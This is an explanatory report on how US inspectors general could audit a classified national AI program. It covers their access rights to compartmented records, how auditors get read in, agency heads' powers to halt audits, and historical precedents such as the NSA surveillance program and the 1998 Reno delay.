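# Inspectors general as a check on classified AI programs in the United States

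## What is an inspector general, and which ones would cover a classified AI program?

An inspector general (IG) is the head of a watchdog office inside a US government agency. The office audits the agency's programs, investigates misconduct by its staff and contractors, and reports its findings to the agency head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of these offices established by federal law as of July 2026. Several oversee the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department, which are the places most likely to host a classified AI program.

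### The office and its powers

Congress gave the State Department an "Inspector General and Comptroller" in 1959. It gave the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare an inspector general in 1976, after congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak internal auditing there. The Energy Department got one when Congress created the department in 1977. The Inspector General Act of 1978 then created 12 at once and set common rules that now govern 63 of the 70 inspectors general. The Senate committee behind the Act was worried that agency auditors had a conflict of interest because they worked for the people whose programs they audited. Congress therefore put the auditors under an official who runs no programs, hires staff independently and can report to Congress.

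The other seven inspectors general have their own statutes. Five serve legislative branch bodies, such as the Library of Congress, and aren't relevant here. The two relevant ones are the inspector general of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the inspector general of the intelligence community as a whole (IC IG).

An inspector general's reviews take three main forms: audits, evaluations (which some offices call inspections) and investigations. The Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general used all three to examine how long veterans wait for medical appointments. An audit covered wait times at multiple medical centers across a regional network, an evaluation covered a single facility, and an investigation covered particular employees in Salisbury, North Carolina, who had allegedly manipulated wait times to meet scheduling goals. Audits must meet the strictest requirements for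 evidence and documentation, under standards from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Evaluations follow more flexible standards from the inspectors general's joint body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). The IC IG's *Divisions and Offices* page presents evaluations, which an office can tailor to the question, as an alternative to the older methods of audit and investigation. Investigations focus on people more than programs, and can lead to a prosecution, a firing or a ban on a contractor. In an AI program, an inspector general might audit security across the whole effort, evaluate one data center, and investigate a manager whom a colleague accuses of faking a test result.

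An inspector general must keep both the agency head and Congress informed, routinely through semiannual reports. The inspector general sends these to the agency head by April 30 and October 31, and the agency head has 30 days to forward them to the relevant congressional committees, with comments if desired. The inspector general must report "particularly serious or flagrant" problems to the agency head immediately, and the agency head must send that report to Congress within seven calendar days. People in Washington call this a seven-day letter. In both cases, the agency head sees the report before Congress does and has time to prepare a reply, but may not edit the report or lawfully withhold it.

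Inspectors general also post ordinary audit reports on their websites within three days. They don't post classified ones, so only the agency and the members and staff of Congress with the right access can read reports on a secret program.

An inspector general cannot give the agency orders. The U.S. Code's *Duties and responsibilities* section lists the tasks as conducting and supervising audits and investigations, reviewing laws and regulations, and making recommendations. If an inspector general concludes that a planned training run is unsafe, he or she can report that to the department's secretary and to Congress and recommend that the run not go ahead, but the secretary can start it anyway. Federal law requires an agency head to finish acting on his or her decision about a recommendation within 12 months of the report, but that decision can be a refusal. The penalty for missing the deadline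 is that the inspector general lists the matter in every semiannual report until the agency acts.

So an inspector general relies on the people who read the office's reports to act on them. Congress can hold hearings or cut off money, and prosecutors can bring charges. But some agency heads can halt a review on national-security grounds, and a president can prevent one from being completed by removing the inspector general.

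### Classification, compartments and being "read in"

The US government classifies secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage their disclosure could do. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, but the person must also need the information for their work.

The government further restricts its most sensitive activities by putting them in compartmented programs, which are open only to people on an access list, whatever their clearance. To "read in" a new person, officials approve the request, explain the program, have the person sign a secrecy agreement and add the name to the list. The Defense Department's legal category for these programs is the special access program, and the intelligence agencies' category is the controlled access program.

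Such lists make sense for AI because a foreign government that stole a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough computers can run) would have the model itself. Keeping the list short reduces the chances for theft, but it also excludes critics about as effectively as spies.

When a private company builds a worrying model, outside testers publish their results, employees resign and write about why, journalists call former staff, and academics test the model themselves. If the same model is in a classified compartment, open only to people on an access list, almost none of these people can raise objections. Academics have no model to test, and journalists depend on leaks. Even an official with a Top Secret clearance who works down the corridor may not know the program exists. An engineer on the list who thinks the managers have misread a safety test can lawfully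 raise it with others on the list or through a few protected channels, one of which is an inspector general. Most people on the list will work for the program, and their careers will depend on its success.

Inspectors general matter for secret AI work because they sit outside the chain of command that runs a program but have a legal basis for examining it. For the intelligence agencies, Congress made this explicit in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* section, under which neither classification nor compartmentation is by itself a sufficient reason to refuse that inspector general a record. The inspector general's staff still need the right clearances.

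### What a national AGI project would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A national AGI project would be a government-run or government-directed effort to build it.

The idea got its best-known official backing in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. Its first recommendation that year was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a critical essay in a policy newsletter, reprints the passage. The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX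 rating", which gives the government priority in buying chips, transformers and other supplies for the work but doesn't let it seize property.

The Commission said little more on the subject. Hyperdimensional found almost no mention of AGI elsewhere in the report of nearly 800 pages, and no answer to basic questions such as who would lead the project or whether the top companies would merge. The recommendation also doesn't name a department to run the project. This is a large omission for oversight because the choice of department determines which inspector general would be responsible, as the table below shows.

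Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, compare two precedents for an AGI project, each of which took about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year. The atomic bomb project was classified and military-led, while the Apollo moon program was public and civilian-led. They prefer the Apollo model, partly because they expect secret, centralized development to feed public distrust. An AGI project on that model would have both an inspector general and outside critics. On the Manhattan model, compartmented access would shut out those critics, so the inspector general would have to do most of the oversight.

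A national project also would not require the government to take ownership of AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a scenario in which the government centralizes AGI development under its direct control. She suggests it might do this through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies and compel companies to accept national defense contracts. If the government took most of the available computing power for its own project, nobody else could train a leading model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

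### The arrangement that exists now

Even without such a project, the government already has a secret process for dealing with the most capable models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developers and the government choose together. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many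 Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

It is hard to judge which description fits, because the framework is not public. The White House finalized it in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that officials had still not released it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records, and sued on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is deciding which companies may release products, and which customers get them early, with no legislation behind the process and no oversight from Congress. This is the plaintiff's account, but the government has done little to rebut it. The Information's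 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

The refusal came in a letter dated October 30. According to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the letter by the small news site Bot Mutiny, the government withheld all 60 pages of the 30 records. One record is the seven-page framework itself, which the government withheld partly on national-security grounds. Another 28 are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners may have early access. The only record the government cites on its legal authority is a draft executive order, which it withheld as privileged.

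These exemptions limit what the public can demand but do not bind an inspector general, whose right to an agency's records comes from a different statute. An inspector general could therefore ask for the seven pages that Protect Democracy did not get, if the office holding them has one.

### Which inspector general covers which project

With few exceptions, an inspector general covers one agency. The home of a project therefore settles who watches it, and under which law.

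| Home of the project | Inspector general | Governing statute |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Defense Department IG | Inspector General Act (5 U.S.C. 401 onward), with special rules for Defense in section 408 |
| Intelligence agency: the CIA | CIA IG, with the IC IG alongside | 50 U.S.C. 3517 for the CIA IG; 50 U.S.C. 3033 for the IC IG |
| Intelligence agency: the NSA | NSA IG, with the Defense Department IG and IC IG alongside | Inspector General Act for the first two; 50 U.S.C. 3033 for the IC IG |
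| Energy Department laboratory | Energy Department IG | Inspector General Act |
| Private company under contract | IG of the agency that signed the contract | Whichever statute governs that IG |

Oversight overlaps most at the intelligence agencies. The NSA is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so three inspectors general could review a project there: the NSA's own, the Defense Department's and the intelligence community's (the IC IG). The same is true of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. Having three inspectors general is not clearly better than having one, because the law requires them to agree on which will do the work, to avoid duplication. If the IC IG and a department's inspector general cannot agree, even with help from a forum of their colleagues,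 the U.S. Code refers the question to the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the department concerned. Those two officials may well be responsible for the project under review.

The Energy Department is a natural candidate to run a national AI project because it has nuclear-weapons laboratories and some of the government's largest computers. Contractors operate nearly all of its laboratories, but an inspector general's jurisdiction can extend to contractors and grantees, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same rule covers a private AI company that builds a model for the government. If the Defense Department signed the contract, its inspector general could examine the work.

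No inspector general oversees a company that trains a model with its own money and signs no government contract. This is mostly the case under the June 2026 order, where companies hand over models voluntarily. An inspector general can still review the government's role, such as how the NSA director decided that a model was capable enough to be covered.

Even the government's half is divided among several agencies. The order gives joint responsibility for the framework to the Treasury, the Defense Department (which it calls the Department of War) through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They must consult the Commerce Department and White House staff. Each department has its own inspector general, who would see that department's share. No statutory inspector general covers the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House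 staff and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the sender of the October letter refusing to release the records. A president could partly shield an AI project from inspectors general by making the important decisions there.

Congress has previously created special inspectors general for programs spread across several agencies. Each oversees one program in every agency involved. For example, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction could audit all federal spending on the reconstruction, while the Defense Department's inspector general could review only that department's part. As of July 2026, no special inspector general was operating.

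## What can an inspector general see inside a compartmented program?

An inspector general who covers a secret AI project is legally entitled to see nearly all of its records, however secret. But the office's staff can't see them until someone reads them into the program, and the officials who approve this usually belong to the department under review. In the best-documented case, the warrantless surveillance program that began in 2001, the White House kept the NSA's inspector general out for ten months.

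### What the statutes grant

Most inspectors general get their access from the *Authority of Inspector General* section of the U.S. Code. Another section, *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, adds special rules for the Defense Department. The inspectors general of the Intelligence Community and the CIA have separate statutes, both in the code's *War and National Defense* title.

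| Inspector general | Records | Employees and contractors | Can classification or a compartment alone justify refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most, including the NSA and Energy Department IGs | "Timely access" to all records available to the agency about its programs | No clause on interviews, but may request information or help from any government agency | No. Only a statute that names the inspector general and limits access can do so |
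| Defense Department IG | Same, but the secretary may bar access to intelligence and other sensitive information | Same, plus orders to testify for people outside the federal government | No, but the secretary may bar access on national-security grounds |
| IC IG | "Direct access" to all records about programs under the Director of National Intelligence | Any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors, as needed | No, in express terms |
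| CIA IG | "Direct access" to all records about CIA programs | Any employee of the CIA or its contractors whose testimony the office needs | The statute has no clause on this, and no exception for secret records |

An agency can withhold a record from its inspector general only if Congress has passed a provision that expressly refers to the inspector general and limits that official's access. The classification system and its compartments rest mainly on an executive order, so on a plain reading they can't meet that test. The Defense Department has a provision that does, which gives the secretary control over any audit that needs information on intelligence matters, sensitive operational plans or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. A secret AI project would almost certainly fall into one of those categories. The secretary may stop such an audit, or let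 it continue but withhold particular information from the auditors.

The CIA's statute gives its inspector general access to "all records" but has no clause on compartments. Congress could have added one in 2010, when the law that created the IC IG and gave it a compartment clause also amended several parts of the CIA statute. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General for Agency* section lists no change to the CIA access clause since 1989. A CIA lawyer could argue that Congress therefore meant to leave the director more discretion to refuse. The argument is weak because most of the CIA's work is classified, and the inspector general's right of access would cover very little if classification justified refusal.

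Under the U.S. Code, the IC IG may also enter any place that an intelligence agency occupies, with reasonable notice and in coordination with the agency's own inspector general. That would presumably include a data center. People who refuse to cooperate with the IC IG or the CIA's inspector general can lose their jobs, and contractors can lose their contracts.

An ordinary inspector general who is refused information must report the refusal to the agency head, who may have ordered it, though the office can also raise it in its reports to Congress. The U.S. Code requires the CIA's inspector general to tell the congressional intelligence committees immediately if the office has tried every alternative and still can't get significant documents. The CIA's inspector general and the IC IG must also state in each semiannual report whether they have had full and direct access to information.

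### The dispute over the word "all"

The Inspector General Act authorized access to "all records" from the start, but in 2010 lawyers at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began to withhold some from the Justice Department's inspector general. They argued that other laws protected grand jury material, wiretap recordings and credit reports, and that the Act didn't override those laws. The attorney general or the deputy attorney general usually gave permission to release the records case by case. The inspector general got most of them, but late and only with the consent of officials in the department under review. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general wrote to Congress about refusals at the Justice Department, the Peace Corps and the Chemical Safety Board.

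The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, largely sided with the FBI in July 2015. It agreed that the inspector general could see the protected material for many reviews, such as those closely tied to law enforcement. But it concluded that a general phrase like "all records" did not override specific privacy laws, because Congress had not stated that intention clearly enough. Michael Horowitz, the department's inspector general, disagreed, arguing that Congress had meant the phrase literally.

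The opinion soon affected oversight outside the Justice Department. In November 2015, Eric Lichtblau reported in the New York Times that the Commerce Department's inspector general had abandoned an audit of how the department enforced trade agreements. The department's lawyers had cited the opinion when they refused to hand over companies' business records.

Congress settled most of the dispute with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which became law on December 16, 2016. The Act created the current rule that an inspector general's right of access overrides any other law, unless that law names the inspector general and limits that access. Grand jury material is a partial exception. Under the U.S. Code, the attorney general has 15 days to decide on a request for it and may refuse on several grounds, including that disclosure would pose a serious threat to national security. The exception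 doesn't apply to the Justice Department's own inspector general, whose complaints had led to the Act.

The 2016 override is in the Inspector General Act, and the statutes for the IC IG and the CIA's inspector general have no equivalent. The Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning could therefore still limit those two offices where another law protects a record. If an intelligence agency trained a model on intercepted communications, its lawyers could argue that the laws restricting access to the intercepts also keep the training data from the inspector general. The IC IG's compartment clause would not defeat this argument, because it covers only classification levels and compartments.

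### How an inspector gets onto the list

The Defense Department's rules for special access programs also apply to its inspector general's office. The department's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires each program to limit its access list to the minimum number of people necessary. A person must have a need to know, hold the right clearance, meet the security requirements and contribute to the program's "execution or oversight". An auditor can meet the last requirement through oversight work, but one person must still nominate the auditor and another must approve.

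The nominator must already be in the program, and the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) bars people from nominating themselves. The candidate fills in a security questionnaire and becomes subject to random polygraph tests. If the approving official agrees, the candidate can be read into the program.

The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) bases who approves access on the kind of program. The department's components can delegate approval to a low level for programs meant to share a capability widely among the armed forces. For more tightly held programs, called "Strategic Enabler" programs, either the director of a component's special access office or the program's own manager approves access. A leading AI model would plausibly belong in a Strategic Enabler program. If so, the manager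 whose decisions an auditor wants to examine could also decide whether to give the auditor access.

There are two ways to get access to a program when its manager is unwilling. The director of the department's central special access office can approve access to any program, unless the secretary or deputy secretary has withheld that power. Each year, the deputy secretary also approves a set of posts whose holders get access to every special access program. An inspector general in one of those posts would not need a new nomination for each program, but the published rules don't identify the posts.

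The Department of Defense also does not publish how many of the inspector general's staff have access. Its security manual treats information about the number of people in special access programs as something to protect. The manual also allows quotas, which assign places in a program by organization and job. A serious review of an AI program might need an auditor, an engineer, a lawyer and a supervisor, each of whom would take up a place.

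Defense rules have tried to stop officials from using this process to block inspectors general. Rules from the Department of Defense (2013) treated staff with audit, investigative or oversight duties as having a need to know, though an approving official still decided whether access was necessary. *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* (2013), an article from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a separate instruction from the same year that allowed only the secretary to deny the inspector general records, whatever their classification. But the right to records applied only "once appropriate security clearances and access are substantiated" for the staff involved, so an official who could not lawfully refuse the records could still delay giving staff the required access. The department replaced that instruction in November 2024 with *DoD Office of Inspector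 General Access to Records and Information* (2024).

The Defense Department's inspector general does get access to these programs. Its report *Special Access Program Security Issues* (1998) covered their security rules and paperwork. A classified 2019 report examined whether inspections of contractors' sites were protecting special access information. The Black Vault, a site that collects declassified documents, carries the nine-page redacted version on its page *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program* (2019). Both reviews were about how well secrets were protected, which program managers also care about, so they are weaker evidence that inspectors could examine a program's technology over its managers' objections.

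An inspector general must know that a program exists before asking to see it. The inspector general isn't among the 20 members of the senior committee that governs special access programs. Staff can report fraud, waste and abuse in these programs without their managers' permission, but not through the department's ordinary hotlines. They must use a channel provided by the security director of the responsible special access office.

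The intelligence agencies publish less about how they admit inspectors to controlled access programs, or how many they admit. The Director of National Intelligence has a central office for these programs. The IC IG and the CIA's inspector general choose their own staff, but the U.S. Code leaves most security decisions about those staff to other officials. The CIA's security officials can therefore affect who audits the CIA. Intelligence employees, however, have clear legal protection when they approach the IC IG. Under the U.S. Code, even someone who no longer has access to a program may tell the IC IG about it without breaking a secrecy agreement, if they follow the security procedures.

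### The warrantless surveillance program

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain international communications of people in the United States without court orders, and to collect phone and email records in bulk. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, could give operational staff access to the program, but he needed White House approval to give access to the NSA's inspector general, according to a 2009 draft review by the inspector general's office that the Guardian published in 2013. The White House didn't approve this until August 2002.

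Even then, the inspector general didn't get everything. Jack Goldsmith, who became head of the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, wrote in *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that the NSA's inspector general asked to see the legal analysis that justified the program. David Addington, the vice president's counsel, angrily refused. The inspector general therefore had to check whether the NSA was obeying the law without seeing the government's legal case for the program.

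The Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, opened a full review in November 2006, after the White House agreed to clear the extra staff he needed. By then the program was five years old and had been front-page news for almost a year. Another Justice Department watchdog, the Office of Professional Responsibility, had tried to investigate the department's lawyers earlier in 2006. Bush never formally ordered it to stop, but he refused its staff security clearances, so it closed the inquiry and could not reopen it until he granted them in 2007.

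In 2008 Congress required the inspectors general to review the whole program. Five of them, from the Defense Department, the Justice Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, published an unclassified joint report in July 2009. They found that only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had access to the program in its first year and a half. One of them, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinions without the usual review by colleagues. The inspectors general called this reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and found factual errors in his analysis. When other Justice Department lawyers gained access, they concluded that part of the program lacked legal support. Several senior officials prepared to resign in March 2004 before Bush changed the program. The inspectors general found that most of the leads the program gave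 the FBI had no connection to terrorism, although some officials considered the program useful.

The short access list delayed oversight. It also let a mistake go uncorrected because almost nobody who could have spotted it was allowed to read the analysis. A secret AI program that let a single team interpret its safety tests would run much the same risk.

The law is clearer now than in 2001, when the NSA's director appointed the agency's inspector general, who had no statutory right to records. Congress brought the office under the Inspector General Act in 2010 and made it a presidential appointment in 2014. To keep the NSA's inspector general off a program's access list today, a White House would have to defy or find a way around the 2016 override. But executive-branch lawyers have long argued that the Constitution gives the president the final say over who sees national-security secrets.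 An inspector general also can't subpoena a federal agency, so there is no simple way to get a court to decide the question.

### A worked request

Suppose the Defense Department has a secret AI model in a Strategic Enabler program. A company trained it under contract, and the CIA is one of its users. The Defense Department's inspector general opens an audit and wants the training logs, the safety test results, and the records of who used the model and for what.

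Before an audit team can get access to a program, someone in the program has to nominate each member, and the program's manager or a special access office has to approve the nominations. If the manager stalls, the inspector general can go to the director of the central special access office, and then to the deputy secretary or the secretary. The law requires "timely" access to records but sets no specific deadline.

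Once inside, the team will probably find the safety test results easiest to obtain, if the department ran the tests or received the results. "All records" covers raw results, drafts, and the final summary. The team should ask for every test run, including those the managers left out, because asking only for "the safety report" will get it the managers' version of events.

The training logs may be on the company's computers. If the department has copies, or a contractual right to them, they are arguably "available" to the department and the inspector general can ask for them. If only the company has them, the inspector general may need to subpoena them.

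The use records are the hardest to get. They could reveal military or intelligence operations, and the secretary can withhold such information from the inspector general while the rest of the audit goes ahead. The Defense inspector general also has a right of access only to material available to the Defense Department, which leaves out the CIA's own records of how it used the model. The inspector general can request those records, but the U.S. Code requires the CIA to help only as far as is practicable and consistent with its own statutes and regulations. The CIA's inspector general has a direct right to them, so a joint review would be better, though it would require another round of reading in.

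If anyone unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general must report the refusal to the defense secretary without delay. The secretary can order compliance or formally bar access. If the secretary does neither, the inspector general's remaining option is to tell Congress.

### Having the records and understanding them

None of these rights guarantees that the audit team can understand what it receives. Training logs are mostly numbers that computers record during training, such as error rates, processor use, hardware faults and changes of settings. A specialist could use them to check whether the program trained a larger model than it had reported, or went back to an earlier saved copy after something went wrong. A team of accountants and lawyers would probably have to ask the program's engineers what the numbers meant, and so depend on the people it was auditing.

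A model may pass a safety test for dangerous abilities because it lacks them or because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring them out, and the recorded score could be the same either way. To tell which happened, the inspector general's team might need to run its own tests on the model. The access clauses cover records and "other materials", which arguably include the file that contains the model's weights, but they don't expressly give an inspector general the computing time needed to run the model. The inspector general could ask the agency for that time as a form of assistance, and could hire outside experts to do the testing. The program would have to be willing to read those experts in, and many of the best qualified would work for the company that built the model or for its competitors.

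Investigators need much less technical skill to understand records of how the model was used. An ordinary investigator can see from them that an official used the model to search for information on a political opponent, or that a team kept using it after a safety warning. In this example, the secretary has the strongest legal grounds to withhold the records that investigators could understand most easily.

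## When can an agency head stop an audit, and how often has it happened?

Under the Inspector General Act, an agency head normally may not prevent an inspector general from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena. Congress has made exceptions for the agencies that keep the most secrets, whose heads can stop an inspector general's work or deny access to information, usually on national-security grounds. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department all have some version of this prohibition power, and they are the agencies most likely to run a secret AI program. The public record shows one formal use of the power, in 1998, when the attorney general held back a finished report for six months. Officials have more often obstructed inspectors general without invoking the power, so they didn't have to explain themselves to Congress.

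### The powers compared

Congress first gave an agency head the power to prohibit an inspector general's audit in 1982, when it created the Defense Department's inspector general. It gave similar powers to the heads of the Treasury and Justice departments in 1988, the CIA director in 1989, the head of the new Department of Homeland Security in the early 2000s and the Director of National Intelligence in 2010. In 2016 it gave the energy secretary a narrower power. The powers of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director are in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), and the other five are in Title 5 (Government Organization and Employees).

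| Official | Grounds | What the official can stop | Who must hear of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary (5 U.S.C. 408) | The work needs information on sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations or other serious national-security matters, and the ban is necessary to preserve national security interests | Starting, carrying out or finishing the work; access; subpoenas | The IG tells Congress within 30 days. The secretary gives Congress the reasons within 30 days after that |
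| Director of National Intelligence (50 U.S.C. 3033(f)) | The ban is necessary to protect "vital national security interests". Any subject qualifies | Starting, carrying out or finishing the work. The clause doesn't mention access or subpoenas | The director gives the intelligence committees the reasons within 7 days |
| CIA director (50 U.S.C. 3517) | The ban is necessary to protect "vital national security interests". Any subject qualifies | Starting, carrying out or finishing the work; subpoenas. The clause doesn't mention access | The director gives the intelligence committees the reasons within 7 days |
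| Energy secretary (5 U.S.C. 421) | The ban is necessary to protect national security or prevent significant impairment to national security interests | Only access to certain nuclear information, intelligence and counterintelligence | The secretary gives the IG written reasons within 7 days. The IG tells Congress within 30 days of that |
| Treasury secretary (5 U.S.C. 412) | The work needs information on criminal cases, undercover operations, confidential sources, market-moving policy decisions, intelligence or other serious threats, and the ban is necessary to prevent its disclosure or significant impairment to national interests | Carrying out or finishing the work; access; subpoenas | The secretary gives the IG written reasons, with no deadline. The IG sends Congress a copy within 30 days |
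| Attorney general (5 U.S.C. 413) | The work needs information on civil or criminal cases, undercover operations, confidential sources, intelligence or other serious threats, and the ban is necessary to prevent its disclosure or significant impairment to national interests | Carrying out or finishing the work; access; subpoenas | The attorney general gives the IG written reasons, with no deadline. The IG sends Congress a copy within 30 days |
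| Homeland Security secretary (5 U.S.C. 417) | The work needs information on intelligence, counterterrorism, criminal cases, undercover operations, confidential sources or other serious threats, and the ban is necessary to prevent its disclosure, preserve national security or prevent significant impairment to US interests | Carrying out or finishing the work; access; subpoenas | The secretary gives the IG written reasons within 7 days. The IG sends Congress a copy within 30 days, with a statement of agreement or disagreement |

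The defense secretary can stop reviews only on listed subjects, but the list includes all "intelligence matters", however minor, and ends with a catch-all for other serious threats. The Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director have no list, so they can stop a review of anything their inspectors general cover, even travel expenses. On paper, though, they face a stricter test, because they must determine that "vital" interests require the ban, while the defense secretary has only to find that it is necessary to preserve national security interests.

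The stricter test may not be much of a limit, because the official who wants to stop an audit also decides whether the facts meet the test, and none of the seven provisions provides for review by a judge or anyone else. The word "vital" probably matters most after the audit is stopped, when the director has to defend that word in writing to the intelligence committees.

The heads of the Defense, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments can direct audits on the listed subjects as well as stop them, because the inspector general is under their "authority, direction, and control" on those subjects. A defense secretary could presumably let an audit of an AI program continue but limit it to costs and exclude the safety tests. The secretary would still have to give Congress reasons, as with an outright ban.

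These four officials and the CIA director can act only after the inspector general has decided on a specific step, such as opening an audit. This seems to rule out a standing order that puts a whole program off limits in advance. The clause for the Director of National Intelligence doesn't have this condition, so a director could arguably forbid reviews of an AI program before anyone proposed one.

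The energy secretary has the weakest power. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the secretary can't stop an audit or a subpoena. The secretary can only bar access to intelligence, counterintelligence, nuclear safeguards information, and Restricted Data, the legal term for information about nuclear weapons and the production and use of nuclear material.

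Congress would get an explanation fastest from the two intelligence directors, but might have to wait two months for one from the Defense Department. The law sets no deadline for the Treasury and Justice departments to notify their inspectors general in writing, and the 30 days for telling Congress begin only when that notice arrives. The U.S. Code's *Special Provisions Concerning the Department of Homeland Security* serve Congress best of the seven, because they require the inspector general to take a position on the secretary's decision and preserve Congress's right to any information it seeks, even after the secretary stops an audit.

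### The report that Janet Reno delayed

The one recorded use of this power concerned newspaper allegations about the CIA. In 1996 the San Jose Mercury News alleged that US officials had ignored or protected cocaine dealers in southern California linked to the Contras, US-backed rebels in Nicaragua. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Bromwich, investigated for 15 months and signed a 407-page report on December 17, 1997. He planned to publish it the next day but couldn't, and the epilogue to DOJ OIG's *The CIA-Contra-Crack Cocaine Controversy* (1998) gives his account of why.

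The newspaper had asked why Oscar Danilo Blandon, a major trafficker, served only 28 months in prison while Ricky Ross, a dealer he supplied, was serving life without parole. Bromwich found no ties between Blandon and the CIA. Blandon got the short sentence for informing on many other traffickers. But in September 1997 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had started using him as an informant again, against international drug dealers. He had told those dealers he had informed only on Ross, and the report would show that he was lying.

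Bromwich had sent the DEA and federal prosecutors a draft in November, but he first heard of their objection on December 8. He argued that much of Blandon's cooperation was already public, that Blandon would be in danger with or without the report, and that holding it back would look like a cover-up. The attorney general, Janet Reno, accepted the DEA's case and formally invoked her power on January 23, 1998. Bromwich notified Congress the same day. On July 14, after the drug investigation had ended, Reno withdrew her objection, and Bromwich published the report unchanged on July 22. In her *Statement of Attorney General Reno on the Release of the Inspector General's Report* (1998), Reno defended the delay as necessary to protect a law enforcement operation.

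Supporters of the power would want it to work this way. Reno had a specific reason, she lifted the order when that reason no longer applied, and anyone could then read the report and see whether she had been hiding something. Bromwich criticized the DEA for reactivating Blandon without consulting him properly, but he called the speculation about a cover-up groundless. However, Reno only delayed the publication of a completed investigation, so the case is poor evidence of what happens when an agency head halts an audit in its first week.

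### Gaps in the record

The best count of formal uses dates from 2009. That March, a former inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security told a House subcommittee that the Treasury secretary could block investigations, and its chairwoman asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) how often agency heads had done so. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* identified seven agencies whose heads had the power: Defense, the CIA, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve. GAO contacted the inspector general's office at each agency, and only the Justice Department's office reported a use, which was Reno's. According to the inspectors general, no defense secretary had used the power in 27 years and no CIA director in 19.

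The survey came before Congress gave similar powers to the Director of National Intelligence and the energy secretary. There is no public record of either official using them, or of any later use at the Defense Department or the CIA. For the intelligence agencies, this is weak evidence that the power has gone unused, because their directors send the reasons for a ban to the intelligence committees in an "appropriately classified" statement, which the public would probably never see. The Intelligence Community inspector general's semiannual reports list the reviews that the office conducted, so a review that the director forbade before it began need not appear. In *One Lantern in the Darkest Night*, a study of the CIA's inspector general, Ryan Check and Radsan (2010) note that most of that office's work remains classified, including its regular audits. Even for its major investigations, they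 had to rely almost entirely on press reports.

A formal ban at the Defense Department would be harder to keep quiet because at least four committees must hear of it, though a notice about a special access program would itself probably be secret. A recent defense secretary has let at least one damaging review continue when he had an arguable legal basis for stopping it. In 2025 the department's acting inspector general, Steven Stebbins, reviewed Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to share details of planned military strikes. "Sensitive operational plans" are the first item on Defense's list. Hegseth let Stebbins finish, and the report was very critical of him. (He also didn't stop a 2026 report on the Iran war.)

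Jack Goldsmith, the former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, was surprised that Hegseth allowed the Signal review. In Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, he suggests that the episode was too embarrassing to defend and that leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the review. Goldsmith is guessing at Hegseth's motives, but if he is right, a request from both parties would make an agency head less likely to stop a review of a secret AI program, though members of both parties would first have to know about the program.

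### Obstruction without a formal order

An official who wants to slow an inspector general down can get much the same result through delay and legal argument, so has little reason to use a power that requires a written explanation to Congress. When the FBI withheld records from the Justice Department's inspector general between 2010 and 2015, its lawyers relied on other laws. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on All Means All* reminded Congress that the attorney general could already lawfully protect sensitive material by prohibiting the audit and justifying the decision in writing.

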